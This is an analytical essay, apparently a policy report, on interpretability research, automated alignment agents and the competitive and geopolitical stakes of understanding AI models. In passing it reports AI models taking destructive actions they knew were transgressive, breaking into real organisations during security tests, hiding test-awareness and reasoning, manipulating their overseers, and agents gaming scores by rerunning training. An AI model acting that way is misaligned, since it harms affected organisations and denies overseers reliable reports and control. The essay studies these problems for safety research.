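If a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a method that catches a quarter of dangerous models finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7 percent. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their own method found no problem, this would be only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model safe, because there was a significant chance that they had missed something.

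No developer seems to have publicly used evidence from a model's internals to rule out a danger. Anthropic is a good place to look for a case, because it has invested in interpretability for years and publishes long system cards. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. It based this on tests in which Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1 and showed several of the same weaknesses. It also judged that the model was far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, citing its own measures of the pace of development and testing by outsiders.

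In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It raised the rating because its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. If Anthropic had been able to detect most problems by looking inside its models, it might have raised the rating before these incidents.

Internal evidence appears in the cards mainly as a way to detect or interpret bad behaviour. Anthropic reported in June that when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive. This is useful because a model that misunderstands a rule needs a different remedy from one that ignores it.

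Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested comes closest to an exception. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using this technique in behavioural audits, deception tests and a test of biology knowledge. Good behaviour under suppression is more convincing than good behaviour in an ordinary test. But the evidence is still behavioural, and the suppression was only partial in the published work on Sonnet 4.5.

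### The pace of capability

The best models have improved by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index while researchers have worked on these methods. By one measure from biology, Anthropic's models improved a lot in a couple of months. Anthropic had teams of experts use its models on difficult problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and asked graders how long it would take to reproduce the work without AI. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes an estimate of 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 in November, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. These are graders' guesses, and no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

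AI may also be speeding up AI development. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, estimated in November that AI was making Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps three times. The estimate concerns an unreleased internal model. Anthropic had written in September that its own measures did not show a sustained doubling, but Mowshowitz thinks METR's report leaves the company no basis for being confident of that.

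Interpretability research can catch up only if AI speeds it up more than it speeds up capability research. If capability research went 1.9 times as fast and interpretability research stayed at its old speed, the lag would grow by almost 11 months every year. If AI sped up both equally, the lag would still grow, because the gap between them would widen in proportion to their speed.

More capable models can be harder to oversee. Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in its chain of thought. Developers therefore need better methods for examining a model's internals just to see as much as they did before. Barez and colleagues warn that the lag between understanding and capability, which they call the "interpretability gap", could widen as models grow.

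Researchers know more about models than they did in 2025, but their understanding is probably not catching up with capability, at least for the purpose of ruling out dangers.

### Can AI do the explaining?

Many researchers hope to close the gap by automating their own work. No team of people could label 30 million features by hand, so they already use language models to do it:

1. A program collects passages of text in which a feature is strongly active, along with some in which it is not.
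2. A language model reads the passages and writes a short description of what the feature seems to represent.
3. Another model gets the description and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activity. A bad description gives bad predictions.

A more recent method explains activations with written descriptions instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model they wanted to explain. The first learns to turn an activation h into a written description, and the second learns to turn the description back into an activation, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ as close as possible to h. Only the description passes between the two copies, so it has to carry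 information about h.

Anthropic used this method when it audited Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other techniques. AI agents equipped with the method were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.

Nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, but a description could presumably contain an invented detail and still help the second copy rebuild the activation. In its AI Forge roadmap, DARPA worries that people will trust such "fluent but unfaithful narratives" too much. People are likely to believe a clear sentence about what a model is thinking more readily than a chart of numbers, even if the chart is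 more accurate.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI can also try to correct a model's behaviour without explaining it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes work from an Anthropic fellowship programme in which AI agents tried to fix ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying jailbreaks.

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once another AI had approved the code, the agent used the method to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

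The researchers scored each benchmark by how much of the room for improvement a method used up:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would close 75 percent of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over several benchmarks, so a method that improved one result but left another unchanged would score zero.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

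The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but no chance to revise it after seeing how it performed, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, against $150 for a person, so the result mainly shows what a developer can gain by running many cheap attempts.

All ten fixes also made the small models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers had set a limit on such losses, but they could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result.

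In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This result matters more for competition because it suggests that a company could use its current model to do much of the alignment work on its next one.

A company that used agents to repair one model would not necessarily learn how the next model works. The agents did use one technique from interpretability research against jailbreaks, editing the internal pattern associated with refusing a request, but they chose methods by their scores. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is unknown or has no benchmark. They also expect some harder faults to appear only during days of continuous work, which could make alignment improve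 more slowly than capability. If companies can repair bad behaviour cheaply without explaining it, they may have less reason to pay for the explanation, and understanding could fall further behind while their models seem to get better.

Automated research also depends on the honesty of the models that do it. Anthropic told investors in an October stock market filing that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The company said that models, including its own, had already tried to manipulate the systems that evaluate or oversee them. An AI that writes false explanations of another AI would be especially hard to catch, because people would be using those explanations to look for the problem.

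### How a shared lag affects competition

All developers face this lag, which limits what any of them can gain from understanding but does not make them equal. Two doctors may both be unable to cure a disease, but patients will still prefer the one who diagnoses it earlier. The value of a relative edge depends on whether partial understanding is useful by itself.

In one kind of use, every improvement in interpretability helps. Suppose ordinary testing misses ten faults in each of two companies' new models, and every fault that reaches customers takes five working days to fix. If one company's internal methods catch one of the ten, it loses 45 days. If its rival's methods catch three, the rival loses 35. The rival gains ten days even though both companies miss most of the faults, and it can gain more with the next model. Amodei had this kind of case in mind when he wrote that the race between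 interpretability and AI is "not an all-or-nothing matter".

The 2025 auditing game, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective, is a small real example. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one participant in New York, using sparse autoencoders, finished before teammates on the West Coast had started work. But a rival without autoencoders could have searched the training data instead, which Marks considered a good substitute.

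Now take a use in which nothing pays until understanding reaches a threshold. A defence ministry might let a model choose targets on its own only if the chance that it is dangerous is no more than 1 in 1,000. If the ministry starts with an estimate of 1 in 10, the earlier formula gives these results:

| Share of dangerous models that the method detects | Chance that a model is dangerous if the method finds nothing |
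|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 99.1% | 0.10% |

A developer at 90 percent understands its models far better than one at 25 percent, but the ministry would reject both. The developer could spend years getting from 90 to 99 percent and still earn nothing. It would win the whole contract only when it gained the last tenth of a point, and would then have the market to itself until a rival reached the same level. If the sceptics are right that nobody can fully understand a large model, perhaps no developer will ever reach that level.

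Governments also choose how much risk to accept. A country willing to accept a 1 in 20 chance that its model is dangerous could deploy it with a method that detects only 60 percent of dangerous models, well before a more cautious country whose method detects 90 percent. The more cautious country would understand its models better but use them later, though it might also avoid a disaster. The Pentagon moved toward accepting more risk in January 2026, when it decided that delay was riskier than imperfection.

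Most of the uses Anthropic's team now favours, such as monitoring models and investigating incidents, belong to the first case. The second includes guaranteeing that a model will never deceive anyone, which Nanda doubts interpretability or anything else can do. He compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. Armed forces trust people with weapons without such a guarantee, but they vet those people first, watch them afterwards and have centuries of experience of how people go wrong.

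## Can an edge in understanding be kept from rivals?

A developer whose methods catch more faults than a rival's keeps that edge only until the rival learns the methods. In interpretability this can happen quickly, because researchers publish much of what they find. A rival will have much more trouble getting access to another company's best model, or to the unpublished results and experience that come from working on it.

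### What leaks and what stays

Methods are the hardest thing to keep from rivals. Sharkey and colleagues include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, so people at competing companies have publicly shared which problems they think matter most. Barez and colleagues released their survey with code notebooks that anyone can run to reproduce key findings.

Companies sometimes give away results that were expensive to produce. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Training the autoencoders took about 15 percent as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B. Anyone can download the collection, though few groups could afford to produce one like it.

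Rivals can apply a published method within months. Anthropic described the features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. That October, a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai released 256 sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The Fudan team worked at a smaller scale than Anthropic, but it had clearly learned to do this kind of work.

Findings about one model don't transfer so well, because other models arrange their activations differently. Suppose a spy stole Anthropic's list of 30 million features for Alibaba. Alibaba could learn what sorts of concepts Claude represents, but it couldn't use the list to monitor or steer Qwen without also having Claude's parameters. Detailed knowledge of a closed model is therefore easy to keep from rivals and hardly worth stealing on its own.

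A thief would get much more value from stolen interpretability findings by also taking the model's parameters. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect models from the most capable hostile governments, partly with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. RAND thinks builders could start now with proven technology.

Practical skill is also hard to copy from a paper. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. The only ones that succeeded had contact with someone who had already built one, and none managed it from published papers alone. Interpretability researchers need similar practical skill, such as telling when a plausible feature is an accident of the method. But they can share working code, which laser builders could not, and they take their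 skill with them when they change jobs. Tom McGrath, for example, studied AlphaZero at Google DeepMind before he co-founded Goodfire.

### Copying a model without understanding it

Distillation lets a rival copy what a model can do without learning how the model does it. The rival sends the stronger model a prompt x, collects its answer y, and trains its own model to make that answer more likely. Training reduces the loss

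L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the rival's model gives to each token of the answer, after reading the prompt and the tokens before it.

This formula includes only text, not the stronger model's activations, so nothing in it trains the copy to compute its answers in the same way. The rival gets a more capable model that nobody has explained, and the original developer's probes and feature lists will not work on it.

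Distillation therefore closes a gap in capability faster than a gap in understanding, but it can still pass on some of the benefits of understanding. If a company uses probes to train its model to make fewer false statements, a rival that trains on the model's answers may get some of the improvement without learning how the company achieved it.

Tools that run alongside a model are harder for rivals to copy. A rival can see that Gemini refuses a request for help with a cyberattack, but it does not get the probe that flagged the request. It could use the refusals as labelled examples to train a probe for its own model, though this would take work and the copy would inherit Google's mistakes. A company's edge in understanding will probably last longer if it is used for monitoring rather than training.

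### The argument from DeepSeek R1

Bau and colleagues' complaint about R1 in March 2025 was specifically about reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI had invented these models, but at the time only Chinese ones met the technical requirements for interpretability research. Bau and colleagues named Meta as the only American company that released large models openly.

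Outside researchers did turn to R1. Goodfire, McGrath's own company, released sparse autoencoders for it the following month.

Americans can learn as much from R1 as Chinese researchers can, but DeepSeek may have benefited in a way that Bau and colleagues did not spell out. Findings about a model are most useful to people who work with it, so researchers who study R1 are doing free research for DeepSeek and companies that build on R1. If they publish a fault, DeepSeek's engineers can try to fix it, whereas OpenAI has to pay its own staff to find the same kind of fault in a closed model.

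The claim about access went out of date within months, when OpenAI released its own open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Researchers have since worked on both American and Chinese open-weight models. The Goodfire team that tried to reduce hallucinations used Google's Gemma, and Cammarata, also at Goodfire, studied Alibaba's Qwen.

The broader complaint is still partly valid. OpenAI opened gpt-oss but kept its best models closed, while Chinese companies still release strong open-weight models. An outsider who wants to study the most capable model available may well choose a Chinese one. Even that model is probably at least four months behind the best closed models, which only their developers and a few invited researchers can examine.

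### Inspection without copying

Releasing the parameters would solve the access problem, but a developer cannot take them back. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make child sexual abuse material after its developer had released it. So many people had copied the model that the company could not undo the damage. Bau offers the National Deep Inference Fabric as a compromise between an open model and a closed one. It works as follows:

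1. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer. The program names a model, gives it a prompt, and specifies which activations to record or change at a particular layer.
2. NNsight, the software that connects researchers to the service, combines these instructions with the steps of the model's own computation.
3. The host runs the combined program on its computers, which hold the parameters and can serve many researchers at once.
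4. The researcher gets back only the results that the program asked to save.

The host prevents theft partly by limiting how much data leaves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the host allowed its users to download a combined 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who used the entire allowance would need more than 230 days to copy the model, and Bau thinks a careful host would notice.

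The same limit would not keep findings secret. A steering vector for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has 16,384 numbers, which at two bytes each would take a third of a second to download. Researchers need to take such results away, or the service would be useless to them. A company that put a closed model on the Fabric would keep the model to itself but would no longer be the only one that could understand it. That might suit a government that wants more people to study American models, but it would appeal less to a company like Anthropic, whose researchers can examine each new Claude model before anyone else.

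Bau expects companies to worry about their intellectual property, so he proposes neutral hosts that compete with neither the model's owner nor its users. Application developers may likewise not want to give valuable training data to a model company that could become a competitor.

The service is now running. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers researchers free remote access, but only to open models, as the project's initial mission envisaged. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and the smaller gpt-oss model among those available, but no closed models. Access to open models is still useful because most academics lack the hardware and engineers to experiment on a model with more than about 100 billion parameters. So far, though, the Fabric has solved a shortage of computing power but not the secrecy that Bau and colleagues complained about. AI Forge, which promises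 universities access to frontier models, may be a better test of whether companies will let outsiders study the internals of their models.

### China's own research

China has funded research on "explainable" AI for years, for openly competitive reasons. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a government agency, runs a major research programme on explainable and generalizable AI. The *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* lists supporting China's "dominant" position in international competition in science and technology as one of the programme's purposes, and the 2026 edition repeats it.

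NSFC funds rather different work from what Bau and colleagues had in mind, although this sounds like the argument they made to Washington. NSFC's *Guide to the 2026 Annual Projects* (2026) lists 11 topics, including designing aircraft engines, diagnosing disease from tissue samples and improving stellarators, a type of fusion reactor. Many applicants have to build known laws of physics into their models, which makes the results easier to trust but does not explain a large language model. Medicine, biology and materials science were already prominent in NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023).

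Only one of the 11 topics is mainly about explaining how neural networks behave. Researchers who take it on must do the following:

- They must explain why scaling laws hold and when they fail, and turn the answer into rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate. They have to test these rules on models with at least a billion parameters.
- They must find out why training sometimes becomes unstable, and why networks come to favour memorising or reasoning.
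- They must compare at least three common training algorithms and explain why some learn faster than others.
- They must use the theory to design a new architecture, train it on at least 30 billion tokens and show that it beats a standard transformer.

This research is about training, the area where better understanding has saved developers the most computing power so far. None of the topics is about detecting deception or hidden behaviour in a language model. If the project succeeds, China would be able to build models more efficiently, but it would not gain better assurance about how they behave.

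The programme is small. In 2026, NSFC planned about five grants of 2 million yuan and four of 3 to 5 million, or 22 to 30 million yuan in total (about $3 million to $4 million at seven yuan to the dollar). In its 2022 guide, NSFC planned more grants, most of them smaller, worth 34 to 44 million yuan in total. AI Forge's reported $40 million is much larger, but it may cover several years, and other Chinese bodies also fund AI research.

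NSFC wrote in a separate call for proposals, *Frontier Exploration of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that China's basic AI research generally lacked major original results and that its rules for AI governance and safety were incomplete. It wanted researchers to find efficient methods and avoid competing blindly on computing power, which is a sensible strategy for a country that cannot buy the best chips, whether or not it improves safety.

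Chinese safety policy does mention interpretability. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, counts poor explainability among the risks inherent in AI models and asks developers to keep improving it. The framework does not set a level of explanation that a model must reach. In the same year, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a government think tank, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

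Chinese universities study the internals of language models, as Fudan has with its sparse autoencoders. Chinese companies do some of this research too. Alibaba, for example, measured how its models distribute attention. It is unclear whether China produces more or better interpretability research than the United States, because there does not seem to be a published count by country.

The nearest evidence concerns AI safety research in general. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in this field since 2017, although most of the American papers have no foreign co-author. Co-authors share practical skill as well as results, so some of the knowledge that Collins found missing from papers probably passes between the two countries.

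### Whether to publish

Interpretability researchers have argued about whether they publish too much, mostly out of concern for safety rather than national interest. In 2022, the H3 architecture showed that research on induction heads could help people design new models. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) asks whether such findings might advance capabilities faster than safety. Concern about H3 helped prompt that question, according to comments on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about the architecture.

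The case for publishing interpretability research is that many people will have to work together to make AI safe, and publication lets newcomers build on earlier work and critics find mistakes. The case against is that understanding a system makes it easier to improve, and most machine learning readers care more about improving models than about safety. Researchers also can't withdraw an idea once it is on the internet.

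Hobbhahn and Chan found very few cases in which interpretability had improved capabilities. This did not reassure them much, because the methods might have been too weak to help anyone. They think that if interpretability becomes good enough to make models much safer, it will probably also help developers make them more capable. They add that a few findings will have most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm should not assume that a major one will be harmless.

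They recommend "differential publishing", in which the audience for a finding depends on how risky it is to share. Researchers would first show a fundamental discovery about how networks work to a few trusted people. They could publish a new probe, or another example of a known mechanism, much more freely.

The people they consulted disagreed. Nanda opposed secrecy and thought choosing the right research mattered more than deciding afterwards whether to publish it. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, said researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a large community whose members would share freely with one another but not with outsiders. A commenter on the post asked how this would work across several organisations. The reply was that, without a better idea, it mostly meant keeping results within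 one research group.

The findings that Hobbhahn and Chan would hold back are also the ones a company would most like to keep from its competitors. A company could therefore cite safety when it was really protecting a commercial advantage, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Barez and colleagues add that the same knowledge can help attackers, which is another reason for caution.

Secrecy also has a drawback for the company that chooses it. Google DeepMind, Kantamneni and others published evidence that sparse autoencoders often did worse than simpler tools, so their competitors did not have to find this out themselves. A company that published nothing could still read such papers, but nobody outside would check its methods, so it might trust a bad one for years.

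### Sharing with a rival on purpose

A government might want to share some safety research with a rival even if it could keep the research secret. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of such cooperation. It might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

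They judge four areas of cooperation against these risks. Research on verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system or data centre, looks comparatively easy. So does agreeing on common safety procedures, because both sides can write down what they already know. Sharing infrastructure is harder, since a computer cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Evaluation is harder too, because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, helps testers find its limits, but it also greatly improved performance on many tasks.

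The same risks apply to interpretability, although it is not one of the four areas. The risks depend largely on which model is studied. Two governments that studied the same open-weight model would reveal little to each other, since both could already examine it. If they studied a military model, they might expose what its owner had trained it to do. The method also matters, because a probe that detects dangerous requests would strengthen a rival less than a theory of how to train models efficiently.

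Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a similar test for the British and American AI safety institutes, now AISI and CAISI, and their counterparts abroad. She asks whether the information is commercially sensitive, and whether it could advance capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. Her answers fall into three groups:

- The institutes should share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident by default.
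- They should decide case by case about early safety research, detailed testing methods and the results of tests on released models.
- They should not normally share parameters, access to unreleased models or detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, except perhaps with particular allies.

Unpublished interpretability research would presumably belong to the second group. Thurnherr points out that research that makes AI safer also makes it more reliable, so officials cannot neatly separate safety from capability. She was writing about a network of mostly friendly governments, and officials would have to be more careful with China.

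The best-known precedent comes from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, say this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war. The early devices were also simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing secrets about their weapons.

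Sharing became harder when one country had to help fit the device to another's weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal, but had decided not to share permissive action links, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch".

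A published interpretability method is like the basic idea of the lock, which one country can explain to another and lose little by doing so. Applying the method to a rival's best model is more like installing the lock, because whoever helped would need access to the model's parameters, and the rival would have good reason to fear a backdoor.

### When a safer rival is worth having

The payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice* can show when a state gains from making a rival's AI safer. Suppose the rival has a chance q of winning the race. The state's own AI would be safe with probability s, and the rival's with probability r. With the rival's safe victory again worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, the state's expected payoff is

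(1 − q)s + q(1 − e)r.

Sharing safety research increases r, which helps the state whenever e is less than 1, but it may also increase q, the rival's chance of winning. Suppose q is 0.3, s is 0.8, and sharing would raise r from 0.5 to 0.7. The table gives the largest increase in q that would leave the state no worse off.

| Enmity (e) | Largest acceptable increase in the rival's chance of winning |
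|---|---|
| 0 | 60 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 6.7 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 1 | None |

These invented numbers illustrate how quickly the case for sharing weakens as two countries become more hostile. Amodei's willingness to let DeepSeek copy Anthropic's safety methods makes sense if he fears a disaster much more than a safe Chinese model. A government that considers a Chinese victory almost as bad as a disaster would share only methods that add very little to Chinese capability.

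The rival may also respond to better methods by using AI more. If the methods halve the number of accidents per use but the rival uses AI three times as much, it will have 50 percent more accidents than before. The American government would care most about accidents that cross borders, such as a swarm of Chinese agents breaking into foreign computers as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A probe that stops a Chinese model from helping someone design a pathogen protects Americans too and adds little to China's power. A method that shows why a Chinese drone mistakes ambulances for tanks might save civilians in a war, but it would also give China a better weapon.
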